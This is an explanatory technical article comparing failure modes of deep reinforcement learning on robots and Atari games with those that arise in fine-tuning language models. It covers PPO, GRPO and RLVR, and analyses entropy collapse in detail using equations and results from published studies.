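# Which deep reinforcement learning failures return when language models are fine-tuned

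## How reinforcement learning trains control agents and language models

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical score for the outcome, and adjusts to make high-scoring actions more likely. In deep RL, a neural network chooses the actions. Researchers developed deep RL largely on simulated robots and Atari video games, and found that training fails in recurring ways. For example, agents may stop trying new actions, or networks may stop learning from new data. Developers now fine-tune large language models with the same family of algorithms. Whether the same failures return depends a good deal on how closely a language model's training loop resembles a robot's.

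In both loops, the policy is the model in training, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action. The reward is the score. A rollout is one complete attempt sampled from the policy, such as one walk across a simulated floor or one written answer.

### Training a simulated robot

RL researchers call tasks with real-valued actions continuous control. One example is teaching a two-legged robot to walk in a physics simulator. The robot's state is a list of numbers such as joint angles and speeds, and its action is a set of torques, one per joint. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) trained simulated robots with up to 33 state dimensions and 10 actuators. Their 3D bipeds needed the equivalent of one to two weeks of real-time experience.

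To collect training data, the policy network outputs the center of a bell curve for each torque at each timestep, the software draws the torque from that curve, and the simulator computes the next state and a reward, for example for distance covered. It is hard to work out which of several thousand torques contributed to the reward. The total reward of a walk is a poor measure of any single action, since a good push-off can precede a fall that a later action caused.

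The usual approach is to compare each action with what the policy would have achieved anyway. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected future reward from following the policy from that state. The advantage of an action is the expected future reward after taking it, minus V(s). The update should make an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Nobody knows V exactly, so a second network, the critic, learns to predict it from past rewards.

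The critic's predictions yield a one-step surprise:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here rₜ is the reward at timestep t, V(sₜ) and V(sₜ₊₁) are the critic's predictions for the current and the next state, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they lie. A positive δ means that the step went better than the critic had predicted. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the method of the 2015 paper, adds up the surprises from timestep t onwards with falling weights:

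Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The hat on A marks an estimate, and λ, also between 0 and 1, controls how much that estimate relies on the critic. At λ = 0 only the first surprise counts, so the estimate varies little between samples but is wrong wherever the critic is wrong. At λ = 1 the predictions for all later states cancel, which leaves the discounted reward the robot collected minus V(sₜ). Errors in the critic then no longer bias the update, but the sum includes the noise of every later step. Schulman and colleagues considered bias worse than noise because noise averages out over more samples, while a biased estimate can lead training to a poor solution however many samples there are. With the common setting of γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, a surprise 50 steps later still counts for about 5% of its size.

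The last step is the update, and its main danger is going too far on one batch of data. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed the limit that most work on language models later inherited. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) maximizes the average, over all sampled timesteps, of

min( ρₜÂₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Âₜ )

where ρₜ = π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ). The numerator is the probability that the current policy π gives to action aₜ in state sₜ; the denominator is the probability under π_old, the version of the policy that collected the data. The clip function holds the ratio ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, with ε typically 0.2. Suppose an action had probability 0.30 and turned out well. PPO rewards raising that probability to 0.36 and gives no credit for anything beyond. Had the action turned out badly, the credit would stop at 0.24. The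 minimum makes the limit one-sided: if an update has moved a probability in the wrong direction, the objective counts the full damage, so nothing holds back the correction.

On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, repeated updates averaged −0.39 without any limit and 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2. The limit was needed because the algorithm reused each batch so many times. It passed through each batch of 2,048 timesteps ten times in minibatches of 64, taking 320 gradient steps before collecting new data.

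PPO's objective can also include an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how random the policy is. For a policy that chooses among discrete actions, it is −Σ p log p, summed over the actions' probabilities p. This equals 0.69 when two actions are equally likely and 0 when one action is certain. An agent with no randomness left repeats the same actions and finds nothing better, so the bonus encourages the policy to stay random. Schulman and colleagues used a small coefficient of 0.01 on Atari and no entropy bonus in the comparison on robots.

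### Training a language model on a math problem

For a language model, the task might be to calculate the speed of a train that covers 60 kilometers in 45 minutes. The model is the policy, and each action is the choice of the next token, a word or piece of a word. One rollout consists of the reasoning and final answer the model writes.

In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced the algorithm that now dominates such training, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

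Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keeps PPO's clipped objective but drops the critic. DeepSeekMath, the paper that introduced it, gives two reasons. A critic for a language model is usually another model of about the same size, so it takes up a lot of memory. It is also hard to train a critic to be accurate at every token, because usually only the last token of an answer receives a score.

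GRPO gets its point of comparison from the policy itself. For each question the policy writes a group of G answers, each answer i receives a reward Rᵢ, and the advantage is

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

where mean and std are the average and the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Say the policy answers the train question eight times, two answers arrive at 80 km/h and earn a reward of 1, and the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an answer receives the same number. A correct answer that blunders halfway and recovers has its blunder reinforced along with the rest.

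If all eight answers are right, or all wrong, every difference from the mean is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations such as the one in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) include a small constant to keep the division stable. Cui, Zhang and colleagues filtered out such questions in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025).

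The update resembles the robot's, but the schedule differs. DeepSeek's team sampled 64 answers per question, each up to 1,024 tokens long, and made a single update before sampling again. The policy being updated is therefore the same one that wrote the answers, so ρ equals 1 and clipping has no effect. Clipping matters only when developers make several updates per batch or train on slightly old answers.

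A second restraint, the KL penalty, matters more for language models than for robots. It discourages the policy from moving its probabilities away from those of a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before RL. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π / π_ref) over tokens that the policy samples and is zero when the two models agree exactly. Unlike clipping, which limits how much the policy changes on one batch, the KL penalty limits how far it moves over the whole run. PPO implementations usually subtract the penalty from the reward at each token, and GRPO puts it into the objective as a separate term. DeepSeek's team set β to 0.04. Many later reasoning runs set it to zero, as Cui and colleagues did by default, so comparisons of results on lost randomness have to account for whether each run used the penalty.

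Entropy is defined in nearly the same way for language models as for control agents. Cui and colleagues compute it for the distribution over the next token and average it over all positions in the sampled answers. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, the maximum is about 11.5 nats.

### Where the reward comes from, and what precedes it

Post-training, meaning all training of a language model after pretraining, normally starts with imitation through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers token by token. *DeepSeekMath* writes SFT and RL as the same gradient with different weights. SFT gives every token of a chosen example a weight of 1, while GRPO, leaving aside its KL term, weights the tokens of the model's own answers by their advantage, which can be negative. Unlike SFT, RL trains on text the model itself produced and can directly lower the probability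 of tokens in it.

RL from human feedback (RLHF) takes its reward from a model of human preferences. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) set out the standard recipe. The researchers first ran SFT on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations from hired labelers. Labelers then ranked four to nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to score outputs so that the difference between two scores predicts which output a person would prefer. A difference of 1 means a predicted chance of about 73% that a person would prefer the higher-scoring output. Only differences matter, so the researchers shifted the scores to make the demonstrations average zero. Finally, they ran PPO against those scores on 31,000 prompts, with a KL penalty at each token and a critic that started as a copy of the reward model.

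RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program. *Tulu 3* (2024), which coined the name, describes a checker that extracts the final answer and gives a fixed reward if it is correct (10 in the paper's experiments) and 0 otherwise. This works only where a program can check for success, as in mathematics, code, or an instruction to write exactly three paragraphs. *Tulu 3* used PPO. By 2025, most RLVR systems used GRPO, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025).

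A checker tests only the final answer. It applies the same test every time and doesn't reward flattery, but training still needs a limit on how far the policy moves from its starting point. In the Tülu experiments, when a weaker KL penalty let the policy move further, its average score across a broad set of benchmarks typically fell.

Most recipes put SFT before both kinds of RL, though the order has loosened. Tülu 3 was trained with SFT, then preference tuning, then RLVR. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes DeepSeek's R1 training as a first round of SFT, a long RLVR stage, a second SFT stage on about 800,000 samples, and a last round of RL with both kinds of reward. For several 2026 models, developers train separate specialists with SFT and RL, then train one final model to learn from all of them. Some research runs skip SFT and start RL from the pretrained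 model. The amount of training before RL therefore varies widely, which affects whether a network has already lost some of its ability to learn.

Researchers also use verifiable tasks to measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. This measure is central to later disputes. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k with large k measures coverage, the share of problems the model can solve at all. If a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, 64 independent attempts will succeed at least once about 96% of the time. Raising the success rate to 90% therefore barely changes pass@64, but if training lowers it to zero, the problem is lost from coverage. DeepSeek's team found that RL improved the model's accuracy under majority voting over several answers but did not change pass@k. They concluded that RL had mostly made the model more likely to give correct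 answers it could already produce.

### How the two settings differ

A robot's policy starts from random weights. In the 2017 experiments, it was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units each. A language model starts RL with billions of weights and a great deal of skill, which RL can damage from the first step. Lambert traces the KL penalty to the need to stay near this strong starting point. The language model's policy is also far from uniform when RL begins, because pretraining has already given nearly every possible continuation a very low probability.

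Each robot action consists of up to ten real numbers set at once, while a language model picks one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000. Atari is closer to text than robot control is because its actions are also discrete, though it has at most 18 joystick moves.

Language models also differ from control agents in their states. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) defines a language model's state as the prompt plus all the tokens written so far. Each action appends one token, with no physics involved, and the only randomness comes from the model's own sampling. Because the text only gets longer, it never returns to an earlier state, whereas a walking robot passes through similar postures repeatedly.

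Many RLHF implementations treat the whole answer as a single action, rather than treating each token as an action. With one reward at the end and no discounting, both descriptions lead to the same objective. However, only the token-by-token description includes unfinished answers whose value a critic could predict.

The timing of the reward makes that problem worse. A robot typically receives some reward at every timestep. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes the usual setup for language models, in which the score arrives on the last token and earlier tokens receive only a KL penalty. The discount factor γ is normally 1, as *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) notes, so λ alone determines how quickly the signal fades as it passes back through a long answer.

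Finally, language models train on fresher data. Deep Q-Networks (DQN), the best-known algorithm for Atari, stores past experience in a large replay buffer and trains on it repeatedly, as do many algorithms for continuous control. Lambert explains that PPO and GRPO learn from recent samples and then discard them. The difference depends more on the algorithm than on whether it trains a robot or a language model, since PPO also works without a replay buffer on a robot. The data for language models isn't entirely fresh either. To keep its processors busy, the Tülu team generated answers and trained on them at the same time, so the policy always learned from the second-latest batch. The team also reused prompts. In its trial runs on grade-school math problems, it went through the same 7,473 questions about 13 times, with new answers each time.

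### The five failures

Researchers first documented these failures in Atari games and continuous control, often with algorithms that use a replay buffer and a critic. An explanation that depends on either component needs new evidence before anyone applies it to GRPO, which has neither.

- Entropy collapse is a fall of the policy's randomness to near zero, so that it samples almost the same thing each time. Under GRPO the answers in a group then tend to earn equal rewards, and their advantages vanish.
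- Plasticity loss is a drop in a network's ability to learn from new data after earlier training. The network may still perform well on familiar tasks, and the damage becomes visible only when it has to learn something else.
- Value-function bias is a systematic error in the critic's predictions, which come out too high or too low on average. The advantages inherit the error, and collecting more samples does not remove it.
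- Primacy bias is lasting harm to later learning from overfitting to early experience. Better data may arrive afterwards, but the network makes poor use of it.
- Reward-scale sensitivity is a dependence of the training outcome on the numerical size of the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged, yet it can enlarge the updates and the errors that the critic has to correct.

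## Three views on whether the old failures return

Training runs for language models sometimes stall or collapse, and researchers disagree about how much this has to do with the failures known from robots and Atari. The recurrence view is that the old failures return because the conditions that caused them are still in place. The strong-start view is that pretraining puts a language model so close to good answers that most of the failures never occur. The new-causes view is that the symptoms return, but are caused by parts of the training setup that simulated robots never had. These names are shorthand, and some researchers have published evidence for more than one view.

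### The recurrence view

An RL agent learns from data that its own policy produces, so each update changes what the agent will learn from next. Deep RL researchers blame many of the field's failures on this changing data, which is not a problem for an image classifier trained on a fixed set of pictures. The data also changes in this way when a language model trains on its own answers.

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, point to a further source of change. A robot learning to walk has one task with one reward function. In RLVR every prompt is a separate problem with its own reward function, and all the problems share the same weights. Suppose the model takes a small training step on answer y to problem x. The probability of some other answer y′ to another problem x′ then changes by roughly

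Δ log π(y′ | x′) ≈ η · K · A

where η is the learning rate and A is the advantage of answer y. K is the dot product of the two answers' gradients, which measures how far the same weight changes affect both. If K is negative, reinforcing a correct answer to one problem makes the other answer less likely.

On-policy sampling can turn this interference into a feedback loop. For example, a model might solve one problem half the time and another 1% of the time. With eight answers per question, it gets a mix of right and wrong answers to learn from on 99% of visits to the easier problem and 8% of visits to the harder one. If training on the easier problem halves the success rate on the harder one, that 8% drops to 4%, and the harder problem has even fewer chances to recover. Nguyen and colleagues call the result "winner-take-all". In their runs on a math model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy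 kept rising while pass@256 fell below the starting model's after about 300 steps. Neither clipping nor the KL penalty prevented this.

Another argument for the recurrence view is that pretraining, SFT and RL all train the same network. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the same math examples for either 2 or 32 passes, then applied the same RL recipe to both versions. The 32-pass version had the higher average score before RL (10.0 against 9.1) but the lower one afterwards (14.9 against 17.0). They attribute its smaller gain to a loss of plasticity. Thirty-two passes is an extreme amount of SFT, so the result shows that the failure can happen but is weak evidence of how common it is.

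A language model may lose some of its ability to learn before RL begins. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that plasticity loss sets in later in larger GPT-style models, though the benefit of added size diminishes, and that signs of it appear even when the kind of training data doesn't change.

A similar feedback argument applies to primacy bias. A model that overfits early writes worse answers, and later updates then train it on those answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* about methods that learn repeatedly from a stored batch, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. They distinguish these methods from strictly on-policy ones such as RLVR.

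In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extend the diagnosis to RLVR by treating pretraining as the early experience. In a small test, they pretrained a network to recognize handwritten digits, with some digits far more common than others, and then trained it further with GRPO. Networks that started from the pretrained weights eventually lost coverage, whichever digits they practiced on, while networks that started from random weights did not. They propose that starting from pretrained weights leads to "lazy" learning, in which a network fits new data by slightly adjusting the features it already has and barely forms new ones.

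But earlier training does not always make a model worse at learning. Schulz (2026) found in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* that small models whose earlier rewards had depended on their answers learned a new task faster than matched models given the same rewards regardless of their answers.

### The strong-start view

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024), a Cohere paper about RLHF, is the classic statement of this view. PPO's critic and clipping guard against noisy gradients and oversized updates, which are dangerous when a policy starts from random weights. After pretraining and SFT, a language model puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens at each step. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that gradients are then much less likely to be destructively large or noisy, so accepting bias to reduce noise has little benefit.

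They tested this by weakening or removing parts of PPO while training two models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on summarization and dialogue. They varied λ, which controls how much the advantage relies on the critic. Reward fell steadily as they lowered λ from 1 to 0, so λ = 1, the least biased but noisiest setting, did best. Clipping was active for less than 5% of the loss on average. Turning it off did no harm, and removing the probability ratio as well, if anything, improved results slightly.

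Next they treated the whole answer, rather than each token, as the action. That permits the use of REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm from 1992. Its gradient for an answer y to prompt x is

(R − b) ∇ log π(y | x)

where R is the reward for the whole answer, including the KL penalty, and b is a baseline such as the running average of past rewards. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with reference summaries and preferred those from REINFORCE 70.7% of the time. The figure was 70.4% for a token-by-token version without clipping and 67.6% for PPO. On dialogue with the Llama model the three figures were 55.3%, 52.3% and 32.0%.

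A better baseline helped more. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples k answers to the same prompt and compares each with the average of the others:

Âᵢ = Rᵢ − (1 / (k − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ Rⱼ

With four answers per prompt, RLOO reached 77.9% on summaries and 64.1% on dialogue with Llama. GRPO makes nearly the same comparison. Its reward minus the group mean equals the RLOO advantage times (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of answers per prompt, and GRPO then divides by the standard deviation. Most of the argument for RLOO therefore also applies to GRPO.

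The margin over PPO may be overstated. PPO's dialogue answers averaged 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO with four samples, which suggests that the PPO run had a problem that better tuning might have fixed. The experiments also predate models that reason at length. Ahmadian and colleagues trained the SFT and reward models with a context of 512 tokens, while reasoning models now write many thousands.

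Later defenders of simple recipes have worked with longer answers. In *Part I*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reran popular RL techniques in one framework on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and found that most of them help only in particular setups. The plain PPO loss, without a critic, beat both GRPO and DAPO (a GRPO variant with several extra stabilizers) when combined with two techniques. The first subtracts the group's mean reward but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. The second averages the loss over tokens rather than over answers. Jiashun Liu and Ling Pan worked on both this paper and *When RL Fails after SFT*, so the views do not divide the field into fixed camps.

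He, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *JustRL*, asked whether the fixes meant to prevent instability cause it. They trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on math using GRPO with the same fixed settings, no KL penalty and no entropy bonus. One run lasted 4,380 steps without a collapse or long plateau. Entropy stayed between 1.0 and 1.6 later in training. The resulting model averaged 54.9% on nine math benchmarks, compared with 53.1% for a model from a nine-stage pipeline that used about twice the compute.

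The recipe does contain one safeguard, clip-higher, which raises the upper clipping limit from the usual 1.2 to 1.28 so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster. JustRL therefore shows that one simple control can be enough for small models on math, but not that entropy would have stayed up without any control. He and colleagues say they cannot isolate which part of the recipe made training stable.

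A strong start also helps only with things the model can already do to some extent. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce one particular movie quote, rewarding only the complete quote. A model that began with a probability of about 3.5% learned it after a plateau of 40 steps, but one that began at about 0.5% never did. They found that partial credit for near misses can overcome this problem, even when the initial probability is negligible. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) similarly found that models could benefit from noisy rewards and minimal training mainly on tasks they already knew well. Those shortcuts failed on unfamiliar tasks where standard RL could still succeed.

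A larger study has since tested the claim that language models don't need a critic. In classical control, *Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) had found that methods without a critic did worse than PPO except on short tasks, which fits the strong-start view. But *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO with GRPO over more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, and found that the critic often helped in language models as well as in control. On math, PPO led when each update used few answers, and GRPO caught up at between 256 and 1,024 answers per update. On computer-terminal tasks with up to 65,536 tokens of context, GRPO needed 2,048 to catch up. The critics were helped by information hidden from the policy, such as a reference answer in math. Even so, if pretraining had removed the noise problem, batch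 size would hardly matter. It seems more accurate to say that developers can overcome the noise with more samples, and that longer tasks require more of them.

### The new-causes view

The same falling reward curve can have many causes, and language-model training has parts that could cause one on their own. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, from Alibaba's Qwen team, work this out for the probability ratio in the policy update. Developers usually sample answers with one piece of software, built for speed, and train with another. Even with identical weights the two compute slightly different probabilities, so the ratio is a product of two factors:

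ratio = (mismatch between the two programs) × (change in the policy since sampling)

Only the second factor is familiar from deep RL. In experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model, the most stable method was a basic policy gradient that corrected for the mismatch and used each batch for a single update. Once training was stable, models with different starting points from SFT eventually performed about equally well. This result counts against the claim that earlier training has a lasting effect, though it may not hold for a model overtrained with 32 passes of SFT.

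Critics are a second example. In OpenAI's 2022 recipe for RLHF, the critic began as a copy of the reward model, which had learned to score finished answers, but a critic has to judge unfinished ones. The training data can also mislead it. *S3AC* (2026) reports that only 5.0% of the starting policy's answers above 24,000 tokens were correct, against 61.8% after 1,600 training steps, so a critic trained only on the starting policy's answers has seen very few long ones succeed. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out a more basic mismatch between pretraining, which teaches a model to output probabilities over a vocabulary, and the critic's task, which is to output a single number.

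This suggests another reading of the λ experiment in *Back to Basics*. Relying on the critic would also give the worst results if the critic was bad, wherever the policy started. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) defends critics on related grounds. It argues that the update recipe caused the instability that led researchers to stop using critics for long reasoning tasks, and reports that the instability lessens when each policy update is small and low in noise. Its training setup used a frozen, calibrated critic as the only source of reward. But supporters of the new-causes view disagree about critics. Zheng and colleagues left critics out because they found no general and scalable way to make them reliable.

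Entropy can also fall because of a detail of the training setup. When He and colleagues added a penalty for overlong answers to the JustRL recipe, entropy dropped to between 0.5 and 0.6, and accuracy on a competition-math benchmark leveled off at 50% instead of 55%. The extra reward term triggered the drop, though the entropy curve alone would have looked like a classic collapse.

### Where the views part

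The disagreement depends on three questions. One is whether a measured change causes the failure or is only a by-product of it. In the SFT experiments by Liu and colleagues, the overtrained model had lower entropy, weights further from the base model and larger gradients during RL. Averaging its weights with those of the base model raised the final score from 14.9 to 17.0, but this changed several of these properties at once. Small updates are just as ambiguous. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) cites a finding that RL changes only a fraction of a network's parameters, which a defender of simple recipes can read as a sign that training is gentle and someone who suspects lazy learning can read as a sign that the model is stuck. To separate cause from by-product, researchers have to change one thing and hold the rest fixed. Schulz did so in a second experiment, where two copies of a model trained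 on identical answers and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on the answers.

The views also differ on whether failures with the same name have the same mechanism. In deep RL, primacy bias means overfitting to the first data the agent collects. In the 2026 paper on RLVR by Nguyen and colleagues, the early experience is pretraining, which happens before RL begins. Moving the weights back toward the starting model should help if the first RL batches caused the harm, but if the pretrained features are the problem, it moves the model back toward them.

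The remaining key question is whether a known fix works unchanged. Deep RL researchers often reset part of a network to random weights, but in a language model this would erase skills that RL cannot easily rebuild. *When RL Fails after SFT* and *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* therefore reset the model toward earlier trained weights. If an altered fix works, that is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism, because moving a model toward its earlier weights can also undo ordinary overfitting. A failed fix does not rule out a shared mechanism, since the only problem may be that it needs too much compute at the scale of language models.

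Few researchers have taken a position on all five failures, so most of the predictions below are inferred from a view's premises rather than taken from a published forecast.

| Failure | Recurrence view | Strong-start view | New-causes view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy collapse | Reinforced answers crowd out the rest. An entropy bonus slows this, as on Atari. | Entropy starts low and falls further without much harm. A plain recipe is enough. | Choices such as a length penalty or a tight clipping limit drive the fall. Changing them works better than a bonus. |
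| Plasticity loss | Long SFT or long RL leaves a model that gains less from later training. Resets restore it. | RL moves the weights too little to do damage. Resets are unnecessary. | Overconfident outputs or faulty gradients block a network that could still learn. Correcting them works without a reset. |
| Value-function bias | The critic lags behind a changing policy. Fixes from control, such as a higher λ, carry over. | Comparing several answers replaces the critic, and its bias goes with it. | The error comes from how developers start and train the critic. Better critic training removes it. |
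| Primacy bias | Overfitting to early data spoils later rollouts. Resets help most where training reuses data heavily. | Each batch gets too few updates to leave a lasting mark. No fix is needed. | Pretraining holds the model back, rather than early RL data. A return to pretrained weights does not help, but practice on harder problems may. |
| Reward-scale sensitivity | Larger rewards enlarge updates and critic errors. Normalization helps, as in control. | Rewards of 0 or 1 and comparisons within a group leave little to fix. | Normalization cancels the scale but inflates updates from groups with nearly equal rewards. A different divisor helps. |

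## Why a language model's outputs become less random during training

Deep RL researchers encountered entropy collapse long before developers applied RL to language models, and their standard fix was to reward the agent for keeping its actions random.

### How deep RL came to reward randomness

*Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes how an agent trained on a fighting game gets stuck once its policy is deterministic, because it no longer receives evidence that other actions might be better. Suppose one move wins 60% of the time and another wins 70%, but the first does better early on by chance. If training cuts the second move's probability to 0.1%, the agent tries it about once in 1,000 turns.

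Reward alone does nothing to prevent this, since it gives no credit for keeping alternatives open. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added the policy's entropy H to the objective. For an action a in state s, the gradient becomes

∇ log π(a | s) · (R − V(s)) + β ∇H(π(· | s))

where R is the reward that followed, V(s) is the critic's prediction and β sets the strength of the bonus. They found that the bonus improved exploration by discouraging early convergence to poor deterministic policies. They credited the idea to a 1991 paper by Ronald Williams and Jing Peng, and PPO later adopted it. The coefficient needs care. In the fighting game, the researchers tuned it so that the agent neither became deterministic nor stayed uniformly random.

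The bonus in this gradient concerns only the current state. Maximum-entropy methods go further and count entropy as part of the reward at every step. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, maximize the expected sum of

r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(· | sₜ))

where the temperature α sets how much a unit of entropy is worth in reward. Because the sum covers future steps, the agent also gains from reaching states where it can afford to act randomly. With no restriction on its form, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the total of reward and later entropy expected after that action. If two actions have Q values of 1.0 and 0.9, a temperature of 0.1 gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%. Pure reward maximization would put everything on the first.

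Haarnoja and colleagues wanted a policy that maximizes both reward and the randomness of its actions because it would explore widely, still avoid clearly bad options, and give equal probability to equally good actions. On simulated robots, soft actor-critic outperformed earlier methods and gave very similar results across random seeds.

By 2018, deep RL had two well-known ways to keep a policy random. According to Cui and colleagues, most recent RL recipes for reasoning models use neither, so researchers could see what happens without them.

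### How fast entropy falls

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeekMath families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on math and coding problems with verifiable rewards. They used no entropy bonus or KL penalty. In every run, entropy dropped sharply at the start and then kept falling toward zero, while validation accuracy rose quickly and then leveled off. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, the figures were 94% and 93%.

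They found that one curve described the relationship between accuracy R and entropy H in all these runs:

R = −a exp(H) + b

The constants a and b are fitted to each combination of model and training data. At zero entropy, exp(H) equals 1, so accuracy cannot exceed b − a. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a is 0.2 and b is 0.6. A model that starts with an entropy of 0.6 scores 24%. When its entropy has fallen to 0.1, it scores 38%, two percentage points below the ceiling of 40%.

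Two coefficients were enough to fit more than 200 measurements per curve. For the Qwen2.5 models, a fit to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of 0.9% on math and 1.2% on code. The algorithms GRPO, RLOO and PRIME all produced the same curve on a 7-billion-parameter model, which suggests that the coefficients depend more on the model and its data than on how the algorithm estimates advantages. The coefficients also changed smoothly with model size within the Qwen2.5 family.

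Cui and colleagues do not treat the curve as a universal law, and they cite work that found different entropy patterns with other models or with data from an older policy. They say the ceiling applies if entropy runs out, and they do not regard it as an inherent limit of RL. When they intervened to keep entropy up, they saw no relationship between its level and performance.

The curve relating entropy to accuracy is best read as a description of training runs in which nobody controls entropy. In those runs, entropy falls while accuracy rises, so a smooth curve will connect them whether or not one causes the other. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) later kept entropy near its starting level and still saw accuracy rise, so accuracy can improve without a loss of entropy.

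### Why rewarding likely tokens lowers entropy

Cui and colleagues also worked out which updates make entropy fall. The derivation takes three steps and starts with a single position in an answer. There the model gives each possible token a a score zₐ, its logit, and turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(zₐ) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

First, consider a tiny increase in one logit. It raises that token's probability and takes the difference from all the others in proportion to their size. Substituting these changes into H = −Σ π log π gives

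∂H/∂zₐ = −π(a) · (log π(a) + H)

Since H is minus the average log-probability, the bracket measures how far the token's log-probability is above the average. Raising a token's logit therefore lowers entropy if the token's probability is above exp(−H), and increases it if the probability is below.

Second, an update changes all the logits at once. Adding up their effects gives

ΔH ≈ −Σ π(a) (log π(a) + H) Δzₐ = −Cov(log π(a), Δzₐ)

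The covariance, taken over tokens drawn from the policy, is positive if the logits that rise most belong to tokens that were already likely.

Third, the training algorithm determines how the logits change. Under the natural policy gradient, a variant that corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the probabilities, each logit moves in proportion to the token's advantage, so Δzₐ = ηA(a), where η is the learning rate. Therefore

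ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(log π(a), A(a))

The ordinary policy gradient multiplies each change by the token's probability, which replaces A(a) with π(a)A(a) inside the covariance.

In this example, a position has three possible tokens with probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, so the entropy is 0.613. One token earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. For each choice of rewarded token, the table shows the covariance under the natural policy gradient and the exact entropy after an update with η = 0.1.

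| Rewarded token | Probability | Log-probability above average | Covariance | Entropy after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | +0.39 | +0.31 | 0.582 |
| Second | 0.15 | −1.28 | −0.19 | 0.632 |
| Third | 0.05 | −2.38 | −0.12 | 0.625 |

Rewarding the likely token makes the policy less random, while rewarding either of the others makes it more random. The ordinary policy gradient gives values with the same signs but smaller magnitudes, about +0.078 for the first token and −0.017 for the third.

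RL lowers entropy when the model's likely choices are also its better ones, as they tend to be after pretraining. If the model instead put most of its probability on worse answers, RL would at first raise entropy by moving probability to better ones.

The derivation assumes that each position has its own adjustable logits, whereas in a real network all positions share the same weights. Cui and colleagues checked the result by training a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO without clipping, treating each whole answer as one action. The covariance and the rate of entropy loss followed similar curves, high early in training and then settling at a lower level. The covariance stayed positive throughout, so entropy kept falling. The covariance was larger on easy prompts, where the model's confidence better predicted the right answer.

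A few tokens account for much of the loss of randomness. Cui and colleagues computed each token's contribution to the covariance in the first training step of a 7-billion-parameter model. The average was 0.003, but the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65. Their two controls, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, restrain only tokens with large contributions.

### Correct answers and mastered tokens

Under GRPO, every token in a correct answer has a positive advantage, and Jin and colleagues identify these tokens as the main cause of the collapse in entropy. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter math model using plain GRPO with four updates per batch, its entropy fell from about 0.37 to 0.018. Training only on tokens with advantages of zero or more lowered it to 0.015, while training only on tokens with advantages of zero or less raised it to 0.884.

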